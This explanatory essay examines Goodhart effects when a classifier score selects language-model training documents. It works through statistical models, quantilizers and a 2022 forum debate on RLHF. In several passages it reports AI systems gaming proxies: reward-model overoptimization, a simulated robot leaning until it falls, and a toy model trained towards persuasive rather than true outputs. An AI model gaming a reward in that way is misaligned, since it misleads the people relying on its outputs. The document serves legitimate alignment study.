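# Goodhart effects when a proxy score selects training documents instead of rewarding a policy

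## How a score selects documents, and four ways a proxy can fail

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large body of documents, much of it from the web. Developers usually filter web text before training on it. A program scores each document for a property they want, such as clear writing or harmlessness, and only documents that score well enough go into training. The score is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the property but is not the same thing.

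In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once people use it for control. This became Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". AI researchers mostly apply the law to reward training, where a model learns to produce whatever a scoring program rates highly. Filtering training documents relies on similar scoring programs, but no model is trained to raise the score. The law can refer to several kinds of failure, and whether it still applies to filtering depends on which one people mean.

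### From a web crawl to a training set

In the simplest case, filtering starts from a collection of documents that all exist before anyone scores them, and no later step writes new ones or changes them. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts it at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes, with 3 to 5 billion pages added each month.

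The developer then needs a classifier, a program that gives each document a score. One way to build it is to train it to tell a sample of trusted text from ordinary web pages. Another is to have a language model rate some documents and train a smaller model to imitate the ratings. The classifier has to process the whole collection, so the compute it uses per document matters. According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), the most common choice is fastText, a text classifier light enough to run on billions of pages.

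Developers then keep every document whose score reaches a threshold and discard the rest. Albalak and colleagues split this procedure into a utility function, which maps each document to a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns the number into a decision. The decision is often a yes or no, though some developers also include high-scoring documents several times in the training data.

The last step is ordinary next-word training on the kept documents. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a passage, and training adjusts it to give the actual next word a higher probability. With a plain yes-or-no filter, the score isn't used after selection, so a page that barely passed counts as much as the highest-scoring page.

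As a running example, suppose the developer wants well-written pages. Real pipelines select for something close to this. *CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline for web-scale training data, scores documents on writing, coherence, completeness and safety. It drops any document that falls below the threshold on even one score, which cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, keeping about 68%. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of English and French language models, was much stricter at one stage, selecting only the top 10% of documents by score. The scores came from a small classifier trained on 500,000 documents that a language model had labelled as low, medium or high quality, with grammar among the criteria. *Gaperon* reports that the classifier reached an F1 score of about 75%, where 100% would be perfect agreement with the labels.

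Reward training uses a score differently from filtering. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied a setup in which a language model responds to a prompt, a reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model so that its later responses score higher. The cycle then repeats, each time starting from a model that has already shifted towards high scores. Researchers call a model in this role a policy, meaning a chooser of outputs whose choices training can change. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies against smaller, imperfect copies of it. As training went on, the true score, given by the large model, rose at first and later fell. A filter has no such cycle. The classifier scores pages that other people wrote for their own reasons, and the language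 model is trained only after the pages have been selected.

### The four variants

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in December 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, a division that LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* page still uses. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined the mechanisms more precisely and gave simple models of them. In their setup, a "regulator" cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and permits only states of the world where M is at least some threshold c. If the states are documents, this rule is a filter, where G is how well written a document is, M is its score, and c is the minimum score it needs to be kept.

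Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. In the simplest model, the score equals the goal plus a random error, M = G + error. A page can score high because it is well written or because the error happened to be large, and the top pages usually have some of both. For example, a page about a kitchen renovation might score higher because it uses words that happen to be common in the classifier's trusted sample. The kept pages are therefore better written than the average page but not as good as their scores suggest, and the size of that gap depends on the threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental of the four failures because any inexact measure produces it.

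In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and goal changes at high scores. The classifier may have learned an approximation that works well enough for ordinary pages but badly for unusual ones, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or the relation may really be different beyond some point, which they call a change in regime. Suppose that longer sentences and a richer vocabulary go with better writing on most of the web. The highest scores may then go to padded legal boilerplate and machine-made essays, which have both features in excess but which few people would call well written. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because documents in the familiar range may show no sign of them.

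Ostendorff's scores from ten classifiers on a sample of Common Crawl provide a possible real case. One classifier, from the open dataset project DCLM, was trained on English text but gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29, against 0.0005 for English ones. Another English-trained classifier, from the Nemotron-CC dataset, scored English sites higher, at 0.49 against 0.37 for the rest. The two can hardly be tracking the same property on foreign-language pages. A strict threshold on the DCLM score, applied to a multilingual crawl, would fill the kept set with pages of a kind the classifier never learned to judge. Ostendorff did not measure the quality of those pages, so the case is only suggestive, and a developer who removes other languages first avoids the problem.

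Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the world, not just select from it. Suppose well-written pages often carry a byline because publications with editors print bylines and also fix bad prose. The classifier learns this correlation. If the developer then runs a script that adds a byline to every page, scores rise but the writing doesn't improve. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. Their other two cases are intervening on a shared cause of the goal and proxy, and intervening on a step between them. They say explicitly that the regulator's own action causes the harm. If a developer misunderstands why bylines go with good writing but only selects pages and never edits them, the byline instead adds error to the score, which worsens regressional or extremal Goodhart.

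The meaning of "causal Goodhart" varies between papers. Gao and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, and their example is a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this example is causal if training makes the policy lengthen its answers, but not if someone selects the longest answers from an existing set.

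Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Suppose a marketing firm has a thousand promotional pages and knows roughly how the developer's classifier works. It publishes the pages that serve its interests and also score higher than their writing deserves. The classifier's errors are then related to the firm's interests among the pages that pass the filter, even though they are unrelated across the web as a whole. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, even weak selection by the agent (here, the firm) is enough to make the regulator's (the developer's) selection serve the agent's goals. The developer can make things worse by offering incentives, such as paying publishers for each page that passes. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

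### Objections to the taxonomy

The LessWrong user grue_slinky, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argued that regressional Goodhart is too broad to belong with the other three. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so picking the tallest person will not find the best player. But if average ability keeps rising with height, even among the tallest people, then height is still the same mediocre measure it was before anyone used it. On this view, Goodhart's law should refer only to failures beyond the error that everyone knew the proxy had.

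The objection is strong for filters, because noise in the score is the one failure that nobody can avoid. If noise counts, every filter has a Goodhart effect by definition, and finding one means almost nothing. It seems more useful to ask whether a higher score still means a better page. It does when the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that error and goal are independent and finds that the dependence between them can matter a great deal. Error alone can therefore reverse the relationship between score and quality, so grue_slinky's proposal to strike regressional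 Goodhart from the list would remove a real danger along with the trivial one.

grue_slinky's other complaints concern the adversarial category. It covers a great deal, from falsified reports to badly designed incentives. It also refers to agents, where the definitions of regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical, and categories in different vocabularies are hard to prove separate or complete. grue_slinky has largely made peace with the mismatch, on the ground that no single formalism seems to fit the phenomenon. David Manheim, in a reply, agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He added that failures among several agents are all single-agent failures underneath, with misaligned goals or poor coordination as their cause.

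That reply fits document selection fairly well. When the classifier scores the marketing firm's page, the score is much too high, and the classifier has no information about why. The reason still matters to the developer, because accidental errors, unlike deliberate ones, don't multiply once people learn which filter is in use.

### Two links

All of this concerns the link between a page's score and its quality. A developer who filters pages ultimately cares about how the trained model behaves, so there also has to be a link between the quality of the pages and the model's behaviour.

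Albalak and colleagues' formal definition of data selection has the same gap. The utility function applies to a single document, while the objective applies to the trained model. Ostendorff acknowledges this gap. He uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, which he describes as only a proxy for benchmark results.

The first link can fail in any of the ways above. It can also fail because the classifier learns from labels, which may be wrong. The 75% in *Gaperon* measures agreement with a language model's ratings, and a careful human reader might not agree with those ratings. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in reward training, where the labels people give can differ from what they really want.

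The second link can fail even when the first is perfect. Suppose a flawless classifier keeps only beautifully written pages. If people who know how to fix an old boiler mostly explain it in misspelled forum posts, the filter removes those explanations. The trained model might then write well but know little about boilers, or cope badly with users who type the way forum posters do. Albalak and colleagues note that a model generally does well on text similar to what was well represented in its training data and can struggle on other text. The effect of removing a page therefore depends on which other pages remain, and a score given to one page at a time cannot reflect that. Reward training has no link of quite this kind, because the scored outputs are the model's own.

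Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions apply most directly to the first link, where each page has a score and a quality of its own. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, which a filter performs. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and adversarial Goodhart requires a second party. It is less obvious how either would arise when a developer sorts a fixed set of pages and nothing searches for high scores.

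## How the threshold changes the gap between score and quality: a worked model

In the simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a page's score is its quality plus a random error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have mean 0 and variance 2, and their correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so this classifier is fairly noisy.

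### Normal errors

Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so a page that scores m has an expected quality and an expected error of m/2 each. To keep a fraction k of the pages, the developer sets the threshold at √2·z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k. The kept pages then have a mean score of √2·φ(z)/k, where φ is the standard normal density. Their mean quality is half of that, φ(z)/(√2·k).

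| Kept fraction | Mean score | Mean quality | Score minus quality | Quality at the threshold | Correlation among kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.64 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.19 | 0.25 |

The gap between score and quality is about four times as wide at 0.1% as at 50%, so a developer who treats the score as a measure of true quality will overestimate the kept pages by more when the filter is stricter. Mean quality still rises with each stricter threshold. An error-free classifier would reach a mean quality of φ(z)/k, so the noisy one achieves 71% of the possible improvement at every threshold. If the error has variance σ² instead of 1, mean quality becomes φ(z)/(k·√(1 + σ²)), which is smaller for larger σ but still rises as k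 falls. This kind of regressional Goodhart can make a strict filter wasteful, but it can't by itself lower the mean quality of the kept pages.

The last column could mislead a developer who checks the classifier only on pages that passed. Strict selection leaves pages with similar scores but still quite varied quality, so the correlation between score and quality drops. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this model it goes to zero, though extremely slowly, as the kept fraction shrinks (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls it "benign" when the correlation disappears but quality keeps rising.

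### The page at the threshold

Whether a stricter threshold helps depends on a comparison that doesn't require normal distributions. Let u be the share of the collection that scores higher than a given page, so that u = 0 at the top and u = 1 at the bottom, and let q(u) be the mean quality of pages at that rank. The mean quality of the kept set, Q(k), is the average of q(u) from u = 0 to u = k. Differentiating gives

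dQ/dk = (q(k) − Q(k)) / k.

Lowering k therefore raises the mean only while q(k) is below Q(k), meaning that the next pages to be removed are worse than the average of the pages that remain. This is always true in the normal model, but the difference shrinks from 0.56 when 50% of pages are kept to 0.20 when 0.1% are kept.

If higher scores always mean better pages on average, the condition holds at every threshold. Bradley Efron proved in 1965 that they do when quality and error are independent and both have log-concave distributions, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) shows that only the error's distribution has to be log-concave. A stricter threshold then never lowers the mean quality, whatever distribution quality has.

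In this model, a collection of pages is divided by score into ten groups of equal size. Mean quality rises by one point per group, from 1 in the lowest-scoring group to 9 in the ninth, then falls to 5 in the highest-scoring group. That top group might consist of the padded boilerplate from the earlier example.

| Kept fraction | Qualities of the kept groups | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | all ten | 5.0 |
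| 50% | 6, 7, 8, 9, 5 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 8, 9, 5 | 7.33 |
| 20% | 9, 5 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 5 | 5.0 |

Tightening from 40% to 30% removes the group of quality 7, which is below the set's average of 7.25, so the mean rises to 7.33. Tightening to 20% then lowers the mean, because the group it removes has quality 8. At 10%, the developer has discarded nine tenths of the collection and the mean is back where it started.

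This is extremal Goodhart without any agent. The harm begins before only the bad group remains, because each good group the filter removes increases the bad group's share of the remaining pages. If every page has exactly the quality of its group, the correlation between group rank and quality across the collection is 0.85, higher than the 0.71 in the normal model, where no threshold was too strict. A high overall correlation is therefore poor evidence that a strict threshold is safe.

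### Errors with heavy tails

The bad top group looks like the result of a systematic classifier error. Pure noise can have a similar effect if large errors are common enough. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain the difference by asking how a page gets a very high score.

In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score therefore most likely combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a slightly larger extreme value is almost as likely, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error. If the error has the heavier tail, the score nearly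 always comes from error. Thomas and Kwa plot an example in which expected quality rises under mild selection, then falls back towards the average of the whole collection as selection gets stronger.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives exact conditions for two opposite outcomes when quality and error are independent and quality has a finite mean. The expected quality of pages that score above t approaches the collection's average as t grows if the error is subexponential and the tail of quality is lighter than the tail of error by more than a linear factor. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large value about twice as often as one error does. The condition on the tails is that tᵖ·P(quality > t)/P(error > t) goes to zero for some p > 1. Expected quality instead grows without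 bound if quality has no upper limit and P(error > t + 1)/P(error > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors.

Statisticians already knew a version of the first result. As *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) recounts, Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which an extreme observation leaves the expected value of an unknown quantity unchanged. Under those conditions, an extremely high score is better explained by a classifier error than by an exceptionally good page.

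Thomas and Kwa call the return to the average "catastrophic". When a commenter objected that ending up where one started isn't very bad, they replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses one skill entirely while learning another. The commenter has a point about filters. If the error is independent of quality, a threshold can't push mean quality below the average. For any fixed error, a page passes only if its quality is above some level, and that can only raise expected quality. At worst, the developer keeps a small random sample of the collection and discards the other pages without improving average quality.

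El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same failure through the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring fraction. They call it weak Goodhart when that correlation is near zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart when it is negative. In their simplest weak case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the error averages 0.1 and the filter keeps 10% of pages, mean quality among them is 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 however strict the filter becomes. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that if an error exceeds x, the probability that it also exceeds x + 1 is the same for every x. Once the threshold is above the highest possible quality, a page can pass only if its error makes up the difference, and raising the threshold further reduces every page's chances in the same proportion.

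A power-law error has a heavier tail and produces the strong case. Quality is still evenly spread, but the error is now at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.1/x)³. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.96 across the whole collection, which is excellent for a classifier by ordinary standards. Mean quality is 0.50 when the filter keeps everything, 0.75 when it keeps 50% and 0.92 when it keeps 10%. It peaks when the filter keeps about 7.5%, then falls to 0.85 at 1%, 0.72 at 0.1% and 0.61 at 0.01%. For any threshold m above 1.1, mean quality equals m/(2m − 1), which approaches the collection's average of 0.50 as m rises.

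The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the larger the error a page needs to pass, the more its error exceeds that minimum on average. In this example, errors that exceed x do so by x/2 on average. With a threshold of 1.5, a page of quality 1 needs an error of at least 0.5 to pass, and such pages that pass have a mean score of 1.75. A page of quality 0 needs an error of at least 1.5, and the few that pass have a mean score of 2.25, so the worst of the kept pages have the highest scores on average.

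El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for errors like these. If the correlation across the whole collection is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. Under this rule, the smallest fraction of pages to keep is about half at a correlation of 0.9, 14% at 0.99, and 1% at 0.99995. For the example above, the rule gives 30%, but mean quality keeps improving until the filter keeps 7.5%.

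The meanings of "weak" and "strong" have also changed since 2024. In the 2025 paper *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, they describe what happens to quality itself. Mean quality stays below some level short of its maximum under weak Goodhart, and goes to its minimum under strong Goodhart. The power-law example is therefore weak by the 2025 definition, although it is strong by the 2024 one.

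### When the error depends on quality

Thomas and Kwa name two strong assumptions in their model, one of which is that optimisation works like conditioning on a high score. This is doubtful for reward training but exactly true of a filter, which keeps only the pages that score above a threshold. The model therefore fits filters better than the training methods it was meant for.

The other assumption, that quality and error are independent, is much less safe. A review of the post on the Alignment Forum called it implausible because a proxy tends to fail in particular domains rather than at random. Classifiers probably make larger errors on some kinds of page than on others, and this can matter more than the shape of the tail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with variance 1. Pages with quality between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and the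 classifier scores all other pages without error.

This classifier does better than one with the same noise on every page when the threshold is loose, but worse when it is strict. When the filter keeps about 37% of pages, their mean quality is 0.74, against 0.45 with noise everywhere. When it keeps about 5%, mean quality is 0.34, against 0.92 with noise everywhere. Perfectly scored pages pass a high threshold only if they are that good, and few are, while mediocre pages are numerous and some have large enough positive errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues state that mean quality goes to 0, the average, as the threshold rises further. Direct calculation shows that it goes to 1, because the better noisy pages need smaller errors to pass. Their point still holds, since mean quality would grow without limit if every page had the same noise.

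When the error depends on quality, a filter can also do worse than random selection. If the top group in the ten-group example had quality 3 instead of 5, keeping 10% would give a mean quality of 3, while the whole collection averages 4.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where mean quality falls without limit as the threshold rises, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. The error has a slightly thicker tail for worse pages, and at extreme thresholds this difference determines which pages pass. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a different dependence, also with the largest errors on the worst pages, that drives quality to its minimum. In that case a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, whereas the independent case would suggest the opposite.

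For a web crawl, the worry is that the classifier might overestimate the worst pages the most, such as spam that repeats the vocabulary of the trusted sample. A developer can't rule this out from the distribution of scores, which doesn't show how much of each score is error.

### Bounded scores and finite collections

Many classifiers output a probability between 0 and 1, so their scores are bounded and can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues face the same problem, because a language model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs. They call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

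For a filter, the bound on the score makes even less difference, because only the ranking decides which pages pass. A developer can replace every score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and the same pages will survive at every kept fraction. Whether a classifier's errors have heavy tails therefore depends on the scale chosen for the score. The theorems apply if some order-preserving transformation turns the score into quality plus an independent error, and their conditions then concern the tail of that error. The curve q(u) doesn't depend on the scale, because it uses only ranks.

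This also means that one remedy from reward training doesn't carry over to filtering. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, because no output can then earn an enormous reward. But squeezing a filter's scores into a narrower range doesn't change the ranking, so it has no effect unless it is crude enough to create ties among the top pages, which the developer then can't tell apart by score.

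The theorems describe what happens as the kept fraction goes to zero, but real filters stop well before that. A filter that keeps a fraction k can increase a page's share of the training data by a factor of at most 1/k. The turning point may lie far outside the range anyone would use. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, quality and error both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail. Strong Goodhart appears there only when the filter keeps about one page in four million, which would leave some 60,000 of Common Crawl's 250 billion pages. In the ten-group example, by contrast, the turning point comes when the filter keeps 30%, a looser threshold than the 10% *Gaperon* used at one stage.

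Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system becomes harmful. That point is much easier to estimate for a filter, because the pages already exist. Before training anything, a developer can sample pages from each band of scores, ask careful readers to rate them, and plot an estimate of q(u). If ratings within a band have a standard deviation of 2, a hundred pages per band give a standard error of 0.2, which is enough to tell a group of quality 5 from one of quality 9. The readers' ratings are another proxy, however. The curve may also turn more than once, so a decline at one threshold doesn't prove that every stricter one is worse. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations for a log-normal error, quality rises, falls and rises again, though they warn that the computation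 may not be reliable.

### What an average leaves out

This model measures a training set's quality by the average quality of its pages. By that measure, the best training set in the normal case would be the single highest-scoring page. An alternative is to add up the pages' qualities. In the ten-group example, with one unit of pages per group, the sum is 50 with everything kept, 35 with the top 50% kept and 22 with the top 30% kept. Keeping 30% gives the highest average, while keeping everything gives the highest sum.

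Neither matches how training works, because a page's contribution depends on the other pages, as with the forum posts about boilers. A second copy of an excellent tutorial adds little to the first, and a strict filter tends to keep similar pages because they all have the features the classifier scores highly. As the filter tightens, the trained model could therefore get worse while the average page is still getting better. A rise and then a fall in measured performance does not by itself show that the score has stopped tracking quality.

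## What changes when nothing searches for high scores

When a filter shrinks a collection by some factor, the share of any bad kind of page can grow by at most that factor. This limit holds for every classifier, whatever errors it makes, but reward training has no equivalent limit.

### A cap on selection

Suppose one kind of page makes up a share p of the collection and the developer keeps a fraction k of all pages. At worst, every page of that kind passes, so its share of the kept set is at most p/k (or 100%, if p/k is above 1), even if the classifier was built to find such pages. If padded boilerplate is one page in a thousand, it can make up at most 1% of the kept set when the developer keeps 10% of pages, and at most 10% when the developer keeps 1%.

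The cap also applies to more complicated pipelines. When several filters run one after another, k is the fraction that passes all of them. When the developer repeats high-scoring pages up to r times in the training data, the cap becomes r·p/k.

Researchers who study reward training usually measure the strength of selection by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is measured in nats. To calculate it, they divide each item's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the new distribution. If a filter keeps a fraction k of N pages, the probability of drawing each kept page at random rises from 1/N to 1/(kN). The ratio is 1/k for every kept page, so the filter moves the distribution by ln(1/k) nats. That is 0.7 nats when it keeps half the pages, 2.3 at 10% and 4.6 at 1%. *CuraWeb*'s filter,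 which kept about 68%, moved the distribution by 0.4 nats. Even keeping a single page of Common Crawl's 250 billion would move it by only 26 nats.

### The same score in sampling and reward training

A developer can also score a model's outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive how likely best-of-n is to return each response. For a given response, let F be the probability that the model writes something scoring no higher, and F⁻ the probability that it writes something scoring strictly lower. If no two responses tie, the model writes that response with probability F − F⁻, and best-of-n returns it with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. The slope of uⁿ never exceeds n for u between 0 and 1, so no response becomes more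 than n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore can't make any response more than 100 times as likely, which is the same cap as for a filter that keeps 1% of its input.

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, moves the distribution less far than rewarding a policy does. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 3.6 at n = 100. Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, best-of-n can never move it by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable, as with long texts.

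Best-of-100 shifts the distribution less than a 1% filter does because its cut-off is softer. About 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), none of the hundred responses is in the top 1% of the model's output, so the user gets a lower-scoring one. The softer cut-off is also more efficient, since a best-of-100 response outscores a fresh one from the same model about 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a hard threshold that shifts the distribution equally far by keeping the top 2.7%.

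Reward training without a penalty has no such cap. The policy with the highest expected score always produces the highest-scoring output, however rare that output was before training. If the original model wrote it once in a trillion tries, training could make it a trillion times as likely. In practice the policy may never get that far, but no setting like k or n prevents it.

Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the expected score, equal to β times the KL divergence from the original model. The policy that maximizes the result multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 1, if one output scores 5 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 148. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential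 tilting and shows that it can amplify the errors in a reward that doesn't match true quality.

| Use of the score | Largest increase in any item's probability | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that keeps 1% | 100 times | 4.6 nats |
| Best-of-100 | 100 times | at most 3.6 nats |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | no fixed cap | depends on β and the scores |
| Reward training without a penalty | no fixed cap | no fixed limit |

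Limiting the KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than capping how much more common each item can become, because the divergence is an average. A filter that keeps 1% of documents has a divergence of 4.6 nats and can make any kind of document at most 100 times more common, which would raise a one-in-a-million kind to one in ten thousand. A policy with the same divergence can raise an equally rare kind of output to 38% if it leaves all other outputs in their old proportions. A KL penalty can fail in this way when the score has heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues show that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

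Like a filter, best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, not their size. In KL-penalised training the size also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

A filter also can't create documents, so it is exposed only to the classifier's mistakes on pages in the crawl. Any given classifier would probably give some strings of words far higher scores than they deserve, but a filter can't keep a string that isn't in the crawl. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so reward training can find such a string and make it common. Best-of-n can also find one, but only if the model writes it in one of its n tries.

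### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same kind of cap in 2016 to design a safer agent. Her "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as actions humans have taken before. It ranks them by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, contrasts the quantilizer with an agent that maximises expected utility. In its example, the maximiser might crash the stock market while trying to make money on it, because nobody had included crashes in its utility function.

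A filter is a quantilizer whose actions are web pages and whose q is the kept fraction k. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's main results. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so if harm is never negative, expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either. If the pages in the collection have an average harm of h, the kept pages average at most h/k. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best strategy for someone who insists on this guarantee and doesn't know what form the harm might take.

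Web filters may not meet a condition of the guarantee. Carey splits true performance into the score plus a part that the score leaves out, and the guarantee requires an upper limit on the omitted part. Without that limit, a few badly underrated pages could make up for many overrated ones in the collection's average, and the filter might discard those underrated pages. The misspelled forum posts about boilers may be an example. Carey shows that in that situation, imitating the whole collection has a better guarantee than any selection from it.

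Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, in a set-up close to document filtering. He collected episodes that people had played, ranked them by a proxy reward, and trained a network to imitate only the highest-ranked ones. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the episodes and another agent by reinforcement learning on the proxy. In Hopper, where a robot has to move forward, the proxy was how far it leaned forward. The reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. In all three tasks, that agent got a high proxy reward but a poor true reward, and selective imitation did better.

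Selection clearly beat imitating every episode only in Hopper, where imitating the top 1% of episodes (about 38 of 3,835) worked well. It did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, a pinball game and a car that must climb a hill. Selecting data by a poor proxy was much safer than training a policy to maximize it, but often no better than imitating all the data. Three small control tasks are thin evidence about language models.

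The cap also becomes less useful as k shrinks. Once k is as small as p, p/k no longer limits anything. If boilerplate is one page in a thousand, for example, a filter that keeps 0.1% could keep only boilerplate. The bound on average harm grows in the same way. A filter that keeps a single page picks the highest-scoring page in the collection, so the developer is again relying on the classifier being right about the most extreme page. If the filter keeps 10%, a kind of page can fill the kept set only if it makes up at least a tenth of the crawl. A developer can usually find something that common by reading a random sample, but a kind that makes up one page in a million is much easier to miss.

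Even a tight cap limits only what is in the training set, not how the trained model behaves.

### A dispute about filtering outputs

A discussion from December 2022 covered many of the same questions, but about filtering a finished model's outputs rather than selecting its training documents. It began with *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022), a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with rewards based on people's evaluations. Buck didn't think RLHF was worse than other ways of getting useful work from a model, such as writing careful prompts or generating 100 outputs and using another model to select the best. Several commenters disagreed.

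The commenter davidad argued that human raters reward answers that look well reasoned, including impressive fabrications, over an honest "I don't know". Internet text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent, and a model trained on that text preserves some of this correlation. According to davidad, reward training breaks the correlation by optimising the appearance directly, while filtering finished outputs preserves it. davidad concluded that causal Goodhart was a huge problem for RLHF but not for equally powerful filtering.

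Sam Marks, together with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, provided a toy example. A model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. Each draws a number (a, b or c) from its own normal distribution, and the model combines them using weights that add up to 1:

truth = w_A·a + w_B·b

persuasiveness = w_A·a + w_C·c

Only persuasiveness is measurable. The two quantities share the term w_A·a, so they are positively correlated. For each additional point of persuasiveness, expected truth rises by

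w_A²σ_A² / (w_A²σ_A² + w_C²σ_C²),

where σ_A and σ_C are the standard deviations of a and c. Selecting persuasive outputs therefore also selects truer ones.

For example, suppose all three weights are 1/3, all standard deviations are 1, and the averages are 1 for A and B and 2 for C. The model's outputs then have an average persuasiveness of 1 and an average truth of 0.67. Keeping roughly the most persuasive 4% raises average persuasiveness to 2 and average truth to 1.17. If reward training instead adjusts only the weights and leaves the submodules alone, it gives all the weight to C, the most persuasive submodule. Average persuasiveness is again 2, but average truth falls to 0. If A had been more persuasive than C, training would have given A all the weight and average truth would have risen.

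Marks pointed out that the filter also has a disadvantage in this example. If C had an average of 5, reward training would raise average persuasiveness to 5. The original model would write something that persuasive only about once in ten billion tries, so no practical filter could reach that average.

Paul Christiano replied that the result depends on a limit on the model's capability. The model's weights have to add up to 1, so training can't increase truth and persuasiveness together, while filtering can draw many samples and keep those that happen to score high. He thought that, with a KL penalty, only such a limit could make training differ from conditioning on a high score. Marks doubted that his example explained the failures seen in practice, because it doesn't explain why best-of-n sampling also suffers from Goodhart effects. He concluded more narrowly that reward training strengthens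 whatever causes high scores, while filtering depends only on what correlates with them.

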